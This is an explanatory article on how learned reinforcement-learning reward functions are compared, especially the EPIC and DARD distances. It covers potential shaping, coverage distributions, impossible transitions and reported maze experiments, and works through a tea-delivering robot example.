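# Testing learned reward functions outside their training data, and how this changes policy comparisons

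## Learned rewards and the transitions they are tested on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behavior by trial and error. A reward function defines improvement by giving a number to each thing that happens. Because this function is hard to write for tasks such as driving a car or tidying a kitchen, though easy for a board game, engineers often fit one to human judgments or examples of human behavior instead. Such a learned reward can be accurate on experience that resembles its training data and badly wrong on anything else.

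This makes it hard to say how good a learned reward is, or which of two is better, because the answer can depend on the test cases. Some researchers want to test on every conceivable step, including physically impossible ones. Others would test only on steps that are possible or nearly so. Others count a disagreement between two rewards only if it can change which behavior ranks higher, and still others test on the situations an agent will reach after it has been trained to seek high reward.

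### States, actions and returns

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen, through the hall, to someone in the study. The robot's state is its current situation, which here is just the room it is in. At each step it takes an action, either moving on or waiting. A transition, written (s, a, s′), records one step of experience as the state, the action and the state that follows. The reward function gives 10 for the move from the hall into the study, where the task ends, and 0 for every other transition.

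A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the study gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that first spends an extra step in the kitchen gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The slower policy has a regret of 0.9, which is the true return lost by following it instead of the better one. If the policy or the environment involves chance, we compare average returns over many runs, and a policy with the highest average is optimal.

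The true reward is the function that represents what people want. Outside the laboratory, nobody has it in usable form. In experiments, researchers write a function to serve as the true reward, generate the learner's training labels from it, and use it afterwards for scoring.

### How people learn rewards, and what the data leave open

The most direct way to learn a reward function is regression, in which a person scores individual transitions and a model is fitted to the scores. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) lists it beside two less direct methods. In one of these, preference learning, people compare two stretches of behavior and pick the better one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adopts the usual assumption that these choices are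 noisy. If the two stretches have returns G₁ and G₂, a person picks the second with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where a larger β means a more reliable judge. At β = 1, a judge would prefer the direct tea delivery (return 9) to the dawdling one (return 8.1) about 71% of the time. Fitting the reward means finding values that make the recorded choices likely.

The remaining method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same expert. Even a reward of zero everywhere explains any expert, since every policy is optimal under it. Practical methods add a condition to narrow the set of possible rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes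 that the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

More data does not remove all of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues worked out how far each data source would determine the reward in the limit of infinite data. If people compare every possible stretch of behavior, with exactly the noise described above, their preferences fix the reward of every transition that can happen and leave the reward of impossible ones entirely free. Demonstrations by an optimal expert fix far less. In states the expert never visits, the reward is close to unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the expert's path look attractive. For example, if a robot has only seen tea carried from the kitchen to the study, its learned reward can assign almost any values to transitions inside the cellar, as long as they don't make going there look better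 than following the expert's path.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the feedback. They observe that most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. If the reward is a neural network, its values far from the training data depend on how the network extrapolates. Those values may be reasonable, but the labels don't ensure that they are.

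### Three kinds of transition outside the data

The training distribution is the distribution of transitions used to fit the reward, and the coverage distribution is the one used later to compare two rewards. A transition is off-distribution if it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, which can happen in three ways.

A transition (s, a, s′) used to test a learned reward may be impossible, meaning that the environment's dynamics give s′ zero probability after action a in state s. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No robot will ever generate that experience, so a learned reward's value for it is likely to be arbitrary. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, use a 10 × 10 grid to show how numerous impossible transitions are. Its 100 cells give at least 10,000 combinations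 of a starting cell and a next cell, but an agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right can make fewer than 400 transitions. A tester who pairs states at random will therefore get mostly impossible transitions.

A transition may instead be possible but rare in the data. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built such a case by hand in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must travel around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the start, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random movement seldom reaches the spot and an expert almost never does, so wider sampling would help here, unlike with teleportation. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, against −5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward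 itself. The result shows that an error in a small, rarely sampled region can make a policy much worse, but because the reward is artificial, it does not show how often real learned rewards contain such errors.

Finally, there are transitions that only a policy optimized on the learned reward reaches. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the learned reward scores highly, and some of those high scores are mistakes. With language models, for example, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and answers while the optimized policy produces another, and that accurate predictions on the first don't guarantee accurate predictions on the second. The gap also grows during training.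 In the analysis in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy moves steadily away from the one that supplied the reward model's data, so the original fit becomes an inconsistent estimate of the reward model needed for the new policy.

Gleave and colleagues found a similar result in the maze when they tested two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a reward and a policy together. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The likely explanation, which Gleave and colleagues offer cautiously, is that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies took but failed on the different transitions an untrained policy takes.

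These categories overlap. The mirage is rare in the data, and optimization also leads to it. The remedies differ, because a broader random sample will find many rare transitions but may still miss the few that optimization leads to. A change in the environment is a separate issue. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned policy can enter poorly covered regions even when the dynamics stay the same, and treats this as a problem of data coverage. If the dynamics do change, the labels change too, and a transition that was impossible in training may become possible in use.

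### Judging a reward by training a policy on it

Researchers have traditionally evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it, running the policy, and scoring the runs with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It does not require choosing test transitions, but it is resource-intensive. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects it as impractical for tasks with long horizons and continuous states, and instead measures how closely two rewards agree on the order of trajectories. The rollout method can also be dangerous in medicine or driving, because it requires running an untested policy.

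Even where cost and safety are no obstacle, the rollout method makes two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when the learned reward is right but training fails to find a good policy for it, so the low score looks like a fault in the reward. A false positive occurs when the reward is wrong but the policy behaves well anyway. In Gleave and colleagues' example, an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the rollout method does not detect the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least.

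How much the false positive matters depends on what the reward is for. If A will always be available, the mistake about B and C has no effect. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity in a reward is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended application. But the mistake matters a good deal if someone plans to reuse the reward in a different building. Much of the later disagreement about test transitions stems from this difference in purpose.

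The rollout method also has a coverage distribution, although nobody chooses it explicitly. It consists of the transitions that the trained policy visits, so errors on any other transitions will go unnoticed.

### Why raw differences mislead

Comparing two reward functions directly on each transition takes less computation than comparing them through a policy, but very different rewards can describe the same task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, its potential. Engineers use this operation, called potential shaping, to give an agent hints along the way. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling by a positive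 factor may alter the optimal policy.

The change can look drastic in the tea robot example, for instance when the potential is −20 in the kitchen, 10 in the hall and 0 in the study, with γ = 0.9 as before.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 | 2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 20 = 29 | 29 |
| Hall to study | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

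The shaped reward is 0 for delivering the tea and 2 for each step the robot waits in the kitchen. Yet the direct route still has the highest return, 29 + 0.9 × 0 = 29. The route with one wait has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 29 = 28.1, and waiting forever has a return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Under the original reward, the three returns were 9, 8.1 and 0. Shaping adds exactly 20 to every policy's return, so the order of the policies and their regrets are unchanged.

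This is because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the starting state's potential remains, which no policy can influence. Single steps around a loop can earn shaping reward, as waiting does here, but looping cannot raise the discounted total above what other policies get from the shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point to correct the occasional misconception that a loop earns no shaping reward.

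The potential must be zero in any state that ends the task, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. This is why adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in a task that ends, although it is a case of shaping in a task that never ends. If 2 is added to every reward in the tea task, which does end, the direct route earns 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and waiting forever earns 20, so the optimal policy never delivers the tea. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that preference data can fail to reveal such a difference. In tasks of variable length, two rewards that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies and still produce identical choice probabilities under the standard model.

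### The Pearson distance and what it ranks

Most of the methods that compare rewards directly use the Pearson distance. Sample transitions from a coverage distribution, compute both rewards on each, and take the correlation ρ between the two lists of numbers. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Perfectly correlated rewards (ρ = 1) have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards (ρ = 0) about 0.71, and perfectly opposed rewards (ρ = −1) 1. The distance is not linear in ρ, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the distance. This is usually desirable, but in a task like the tea delivery it means that a harmful constant goes undetected.

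Shaping does change the distance. Over the three transitions in the table, weighted equally, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of about −0.55 and hence a distance of 0.88. This is greater than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards, even though both rewards describe the same task. The effect is also large in less contrived settings. Wulfe and colleagues compared a true reward with a shaped copy of itself in two simulated tasks. On transitions from random actions, the raw Pearson distance was 0.642 in a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls on the way to a goal, and 0.369 in a task with a robotic arm. On an expert's transitions, the distance for the arm task fell to 0.089, so changing only the coverage distribution reduced it by about a factor of four.

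Correlating the returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards only partly solves the problem. If every episode starts in the same state, and episodes also end in the same state or run indefinitely, shaping adds the same amount to each return and doesn't affect the correlation. Gleave and colleagues show that with two or more possible starting states, a suitable potential can move the distance between any two rewards toward 0 or 1.

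The better-known methods therefore rewrite both rewards in a standard form before correlating them, a step called canonicalization. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) does this without using the environment's dynamics, while the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Both are pseudometrics, which behave like ordinary distances except that two different functions can be at distance zero, as is desired when one is a shaped copy of the other.

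A distance of this kind ranks reward functions by how close they are to the true reward. To check the ranking, researchers train a policy on each reward and see whether smaller distances go with higher true returns. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, policies trained on a regression reward and a preference reward scored −5.47 and −5.57, while those trained on the two adversarial rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. A useful distance must separate the first pair from the second. The order within the first pair hardly matters, and it reversed in a version of the maze with the wall moved.

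However, the check is itself a rollout, so it is subject to the rollout method's errors. In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing-balls task, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.61 (standard error 0.41), the lowest of the six rewards tested. Policies trained on a shaped copy of the true reward, which has the same optimal policies, averaged 12.0 (standard error 0.20), presumably because shaping made the task easier to learn.

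## The case for comparing rewards on all transitions, including impossible ones

A robot that learns its reward in one building may later work in another, where the doors connect different rooms. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for this kind of change. They assume that a tester knows the states, actions and discount factor, but not where episodes will start or how the environment will respond to an action. Both can change between training and deployment, so a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. On this view, a comparison should take the rewards of such transitions into account.

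The tea robot's reward has a defect of this kind. It rewards only the move from the hall into the study. If a door is added between the kitchen and the study, the robot gets no reward for carrying the tea through it, so its best policy is still to go through the hall. Under a second reward, which gives 10 for entering the study from either room, its best policy would be to use the new door. The two rewards agree on every transition that is possible in the original building, so no test limited to those transitions can distinguish them.

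Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent only if positive rescaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other on every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states and actions. Wulfe and colleagues criticize EPIC on other grounds, but they grant that if nobody knows the dynamics, it is justifiable to call two rewards different when they disagree only on unfamiliar transitions.

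### The canonical form

The canonical form that EPIC gives to a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters are the transition being rewritten. S and S′ are independent draws from the same distribution over states, A is a draw from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws.

Suppose someone has shaped R by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average of R(s, A, S′) is the mean reward for going from s to a random state. Shaping lowers this average by Φ(s), so subtracting it from the shaped reward cancels the −Φ(s) term. Adding the average of γR(s′, A, S′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way. These two corrections leave a term that depends on the mean potential over all states. Subtracting the average of γR(S, A, S′) removes that term, along with any constant added to the reward.

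In the earlier tea robot example, with γ = 0.9 and the three rooms equally likely, the original and shaped rewards come out the same.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| Hall to study | 10 | 0 | 5.67 |

From the kitchen, the shaped rewards for ending up in the kitchen, the hall and the study are 2, 29 and 20, with a mean of 17. The mean over all nine pairs of rooms is 1.44. The canonical value of the reward for waiting in the kitchen is therefore 2 + 0.9 × 17 − 17 − 0.9 × 1.44 = −1.

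One of those numbers, 20, is the reward for going from the kitchen to the study in one step, which the robot cannot do. Five of the nine pairs are impossible in this task, since the robot can only wait or move to the next room and the task ends in the study. They enter the calculation because S and S′ are drawn independently. If S′ followed the building's layout, the mean potential of the next room would depend on the room the robot was leaving. The residue would then vary between transitions, and subtracting a single overall average could not remove it. Independent draws also keep the canonical form free of assumptions about the dynamics, as Gleave and colleagues want.

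Impossible pairs affect the result only if the reward takes the next state as an input. For a reward that depends on the current state alone, the formula reduces to γ times the reward of s′, minus a constant, so the pairing of states has no effect. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predicting rewards from observations and a goal in words, relies on a simplification of this kind. Its "EPIC distance" is just the Pearson distance between predicted and true rewards. The dispute over impossible transitions does not affect such uses.

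### From canonical form to distance

EPIC's second step computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over transitions from the coverage distribution. These transitions can all be possible ones. But the averages inside the canonical form use independently paired states, whatever the coverage distribution is.

The two tea rewards, for example, differ only on the move from kitchen to study, which the original building doesn't allow. Over the four transitions it does allow, weighted equally, their raw Pearson distance is 0. Their EPIC distance over the same four transitions is 0.24, because EPIC includes the reward for the kitchen-to-study move in the average for every transition that starts or ends in the kitchen.

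An error on an impossible transition also enters through the canonicalizing correction. Gleave and colleagues show that if a reward is off by λ on one transition (x, u, x′), the correction changes by at most λ(1 + γp(x))q(u)p(x′), where p and q are the probabilities of drawing those states and that action. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, all equally likely, that is about 0.0025λ. They conclude that the distributions used for averaging should be broad, so that no single transition has much influence. The total effect can still be larger if a learned reward is wrong in the same direction on a large share of the impossible transitions, since those errors add up.

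In continuous tasks, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages by sampling. Their standard setting uses 32,768 transitions for the correlation and another 32,768 samples of states and actions for the averages, which requires about a billion reward evaluations. With 4,096 of each, 25 comparisons in a simple simulated task took 17 seconds, while training policies for the rewards took over four hours.

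These comparisons require a reference reward. Yu and colleagues consider such distances particularly suitable for evaluation on stored data when the dataset includes true rewards, but datasets outside benchmarks rarely do. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could pay once for a large human dataset and fit a stand-in reward to it. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true one is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. When there is no stand-in, they suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards among those that different methods produce, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be right. This approach is weaker because methods trained on the same flawed data could agree on the same mistake.

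### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B. With finitely many states and actions, the loss under R_A from following π_B instead of π_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖(1 − γ)⁻¹D,

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of the reward. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ is there because errors accumulate over a long run. The environment's dynamics affect the bound only through K, so one distance can serve for environments that the tester has never seen.

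K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal policies do. For any transition, K times the coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. In the tea task, the optimal policy always goes from hall to study at the second step. If the coverage distribution gives that transition a weight of 1%, K must be at least 100. If the transition has no weight, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee. A tester who does not know where the optimal policies go therefore needs broad coverage.

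However, because probabilities sum to one, putting weight on impossible transitions leaves less for the possible ones. The 100-cell grid has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and if the weight is spread evenly over all of them, K can be as high as 40,000. If each action has a single outcome, only 400 of those transitions are possible, and spreading the weight evenly over them alone keeps K to at most 400. For continuous spaces, where single points have zero probability, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards vary smoothly and replace K with a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution.

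Even with the lower figure, the bound is too large to be numerically useful. With K = 400, γ = 0.99 and ‖R_A‖ = 1, it is 640,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0003. The best learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze had a distance of 0.026. The theorem does establish that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

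The proof also doesn't fully match how researchers use EPIC. It relies on the canonical rewards having a mean of zero over the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues show this for coverage in which state, action and next state are all independent, which includes many impossible transitions. Their experiments mostly draw coverage from an agent's actual runs, where the mean need not be zero. Subtracting the mean would probably repair the argument, since adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how policies rank in the never-ending tasks that the theorem covers. But ‖R_A‖ would then also have to account for the reward's size on the independent pairs.

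The guarantee holds in only one direction, so a large distance does not imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could imply high regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. *STARC* (2023), which sets out a general framework for reward distances, proves that no distance of EPIC's kind meets a stricter condition on regret, called soundness.

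### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues used the PointMaze task to test whether the distance predicts anything in practice. They compared EPIC with two baselines of their own. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes, which shaping can distort. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other, and measures the remaining difference. The search uses gradient descent and often fails to find the closest match. In a simpler task, where an agent moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was below 0.001 with EPIC, 0.58 with NPEC and 0.56 with ERC.

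The maze experiment involved four learned rewards. Regress is a network trained by regression, and Pref is one trained by preference learning. AIRL SO and AIRL SA are adversarial rewards; AIRL SO depends only on the state, while AIRL SA also depends on the action. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: runs of a policy that acts at random, runs of an expert, and runs that switch between the two with 5% probability at each step. They measured all these distances in the original maze (Train). They then trained new policies on each reward with nine random seeds, both in Train and in a maze with the wall moved (Test), where a policy from Train runs straight into the wall.

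| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | True return, Train | True return, Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL SO | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL SA | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

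The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones and rank all four in the same order under every coverage distribution and in both mazes. The reversal within the good pair in the Test maze is striking because policies trained on Pref outperformed even those trained on the true reward. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so this is unlikely to be noise. It probably reflects how easy each reward is to learn from more than how accurate each one is, since no reward can be more accurate than the true one.

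Of the three methods, EPIC's results also changed the least with coverage. Measured by EPIC, AIRL SO was about 8 times as far from the true reward as Pref under random coverage and about 5 times as far under expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 96 to 2 with NPEC and from 22 to 1.5 with ERC. However, EPIC detected the error in the Mirage reward only under the mixed coverage.

Four rewards that fall into two widely separated groups are weak evidence for a ranking method, although Gleave and colleagues add some support by showing that distance and regret also decreased together during reward training. Regress and Pref were trained on the same kinds of runs that later served as coverage distributions, so the correlation step tested them on transitions similar to their training data. Only the averages in the canonical form included other transitions. The table therefore cannot show how EPIC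 would perform if the coverage distribution were much wider than the training data.

### Deliberately bad coverage

A second test, in which Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose poor coverage distributions, is more informative on that point. Two of the distributions consist largely of impossible transitions. One, called Shuffled in the table below, takes states, actions and next states from random runs and combines them independently. The other, Ind, generates states and next states from random numbers rather than from runs. The remaining two distributions contain only possible transitions but cover a narrow range of them. Jail confines a random policy to a small square that excludes the goal, and Wrong corner uses a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

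| Coverage | Regress | Pref | AIRL SO | AIRL SA | Order under EPIC | Order under NPEC | Order under ERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.573 | 0.771 | Same | Same | Not computable |
| Ind | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.541 | 0.628 | Same | Same | Not computable |
| Jail | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.713 | 0.558 | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Wrong corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.710 | 0.669 | Changed | Changed | Changed |

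The four numerical columns are EPIC distances. ERC needs complete episodes, which independently drawn transitions do not form.

Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of these distributions, but their figures show two changes. Under Wrong corner, AIRL SA is closer to the true reward than AIRL SO, and the confidence intervals are far too narrow for this to be sampling error. By this count EPIC did no better than NPEC, whose ranking also changed twice, while ERC's ranking changed in both cases where it could run. EPIC's change under Wrong corner is mild because it swaps two bad rewards and would not lead anyone to choose a bad reward over a good one. The change under Jail is serious because Regress, one of the two good rewards, ends up farther from the true reward than AIRL SA.

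Both of EPIC's failures came from narrow coverage of possible transitions. The two distributions with many impossible transitions preserved the order, which is some evidence for Gleave and colleagues' position and against the idea that a few impossible transitions ruin a comparison. However, they made the rewards harder to tell apart. The worst reward was about 22 times as far away as the best under random coverage, 6 times under Shuffled, and only 1.6 times under Ind. Regress's distance rose roughly elevenfold between random coverage and Ind, as one would expect if the network's values were much less accurate on made-up transitions. With gaps as small as those under Ind, slightly worse extrapolation could have reversed the order. The maze may also be an easy case, because it has few input dimensions and small networks are less able to produce erratic outputs.

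### Broad coverage over plausible transitions

Gleave and colleagues recommend "broad coverage over plausible transitions" rather than testing everywhere, and they criticize Ind for wasting probability on teleportation. They consider an expert's runs too narrow and prefer a mixture of expert and random behavior. This fits the regret bound, in which both missing and superfluous transitions increase K.

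The advice applies only to the coverage distribution, not to the averages in the canonical form. A tester who follows it exactly will still evaluate the learned reward on thousands of impossible pairs, because EPIC needs independent draws to cancel shaping. The tester therefore correlates rewards over plausible transitions but canonicalizes them over all transitions. Which transitions are plausible also depends on what the tester expects to change. The step from kitchen to study is plausible if the tester knows that a door will be installed between them.

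A recent application departed from the advice and got a less encouraging result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the result. It measured the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the task's reference reward. All 1,024 coverage transitions came from a competent policy. The distances averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on four other control tasks, against 0.74. Smaller distances did not go with better benchmark scores. The rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 and +0.08, and they would have been clearly negative if distance were a useful predictor.

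There are several possible explanations, and the study does not show which are correct. Coverage from a competent policy misses the states that a weak policy often visits. EPIC also ignores shaping by design, yet shaping can determine whether a policy learns the task within a fixed training budget. Finally, most of the distances fall in a range where the maze experiment has no data. Under the three ordinary coverage distributions, every good reward in the maze had a distance of 0.10 or less, and every bad one had a distance above 0.40. That experiment showed that EPIC can distinguish very good rewards from very bad ones, but most of the rewards written by language models fell between those extremes.

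## The case for comparing rewards only on transitions close to possible ones

EPIC averages over impossible transitions so that one comparison can apply to many environments. Wulfe and colleagues object that this is useful only if a reward's values on those transitions are meaningful. A person who writes a reward by hand can decide what teleporting across a room should be worth, but a learned reward's value for it is arbitrary. For instance, one of their networks takes squared distances between s and s′ as inputs. These distances are small in the training data but can be very large for randomly paired states.

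Impossible pairs can make up most of what EPIC averages, and they make up more than 96% of it in the 10 × 10 grid described earlier. An error on any single pair has little influence, but in such cases the correction as a whole depends almost entirely on values that no label supports, so the distance may largely measure noise.

The maze results in EPIC's favor are not conclusive. Wulfe and colleagues point out that the maze's true reward depends only on the current state and action, so networks fitted to it tend to ignore the next state, and impossible transitions then have little effect.

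They propose a method called DARD, which uses knowledge of the dynamics instead. It requires a transition model, which may be learned, and assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after training. They consider this reasonable in many physical settings. One use they have in mind is a deployed system whose developers regularly retrain its reward on new data. Before releasing each version, the developers could compare it with the previous one and inspect the cases where the two differ. Both rewards are learned, so both have arbitrary values for teleportation, and EPIC could report a large change when nothing relevant had changed.

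### The DARD transformation

DARD keeps EPIC's two steps and changes only the first, the rewriting of each reward. For a reward R, the new form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

The lowercase letters again stand for the transition being rewritten, and A is a randomly drawn action. S′ is a state that the transition model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one that it predicts after a random action in s′. The two methods therefore average over different states:

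| Term | States EPIC uses | States DARD uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the transition itself | s and s′ | s and s′ |
| Plus γ times the mean reward for leaving s′ | s′ and any state | s′ and a state that can follow it |
| Minus the mean reward for leaving s | s and any state | s and a state that can follow it |
| Minus γ times a mean reward between two random states | Any two states | A state that can follow s, and a state that can follow s′ |

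The second and third terms contain only possible transitions if the transition model is accurate. The last term may also contain impossible ones, as explained below. It also varies by transition, whereas EPIC's last term is constant.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the two transformations are the same if every state can lead to every other under every action. No transition is impossible in such an environment, so DARD excludes none.

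### Why shaping still cancels

Shaping the reward by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every transition changes each term of the transformation as follows, where Φ(S′) and Φ(S″) denote average potentials.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | −γΦ(S′) + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | −γ²Φ(S″) + γΦ(S′) |

The four changes add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped copy have the same transformed values and a distance of zero. The proof requires only that S′ and S″ each keep the same distribution wherever they appear. Shaping therefore cancels even when the transition model is wrong, although the model's errors can affect the comparison in other ways.

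The tea robot's wait in the kitchen provides a numerical check. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 2 for waiting there and 29 for moving to the hall. If the robot is equally likely to wait or move, the mean shaped reward for transitions starting in the kitchen is 15.5. Since s and s′ are both the kitchen, S′ and S″ can each be the kitchen or the hall. These four combinations have shaped rewards of 2, 29, −28 and −1, with a mean of 0.5. The transformed value is 2 + 0.9 × 15.5 − 15.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The original reward is 0 on all these transitions, so its transformed value is also 0.

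One of the four numbers, −28, is the reward for going from the hall back to the kitchen, which this robot cannot do. The calculation includes it because the last term pairs S′, a state that can follow s, with S″, a state that can follow s′, even if S″ cannot follow S′. For example, if a robot can move at most one meter per step, S′ may lie a meter behind s, s′ a meter ahead of s, and S″ a meter beyond s′. The last term then includes the reward for a three-meter jump. Wulfe and colleagues therefore describe these transitions as much closer to realizable than EPIC's, but do not claim that all of them are possible.

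The last term has to run from S′ to S″ because the other terms leave the potentials of those two states uncancelled. The reward for a genuine next step from S′ would instead add the potential of another state and leave that of S″ uncancelled. The leftover potentials vary with s and s′, so a single overall average like EPIC's could not remove them.

Nyanhongo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they designed a successor, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Their first version used only possible transitions, meaning pairs of states in which the second can follow the first, and it did not cancel shaping completely. They added four more terms to cancel the shaping that remained. Of the eight terms in the final formula, six use possible transitions and two still use transitions that may be impossible.

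### Sampling and cost

In small environments a program can compute the averages exactly. For larger ones, Wulfe and colleagues use a sampling procedure:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. For each one, choose N_A actions and use the transition model to predict N_T next states from s after each action. Do the same from s′.
3. Average the rewards for the predicted steps out of s, and separately for those out of s′.
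4. Pair every state predicted from s with every state predicted from s′ and average the rewards for going from the first to the second, using the action that led to the second.
5. Combine the averages according to the formula, do this for both rewards, and compute their Pearson distance.

The fourth step accounts for most of the computation. It requires (N_A N_T)² reward evaluations for each transition, so the total grows in proportion to N_V N_A² N_T². Wulfe and colleagues used 100,000 transitions in each of their two tasks. In the bouncing-balls task, an action has two components, and they used eight evenly spaced values of each, giving 64 actions. Their models predict a single next state per action, so N_T = 1. Each transition therefore requires 1 + 64 + 64 + 4,096 = 4,225 evaluations, which comes to about 420 million for each reward across all transitions. In the robotic-arm task they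 used 16 actions, so the total was about 29 million.

EPIC's standard setting requires about a billion evaluations, so DARD did not need more evaluations than EPIC. EPIC saves computation because its last average is a constant, which Gleave and colleagues leave out. DARD compensates by averaging over a few dozen nearby states, while EPIC uses 32,768. However, DARD also has to run the transition model, about 128 times per transition in the bouncing-balls task. This takes little computation in that task, where a formula moves each ball at constant velocity, but the arm task needed a physics simulator.

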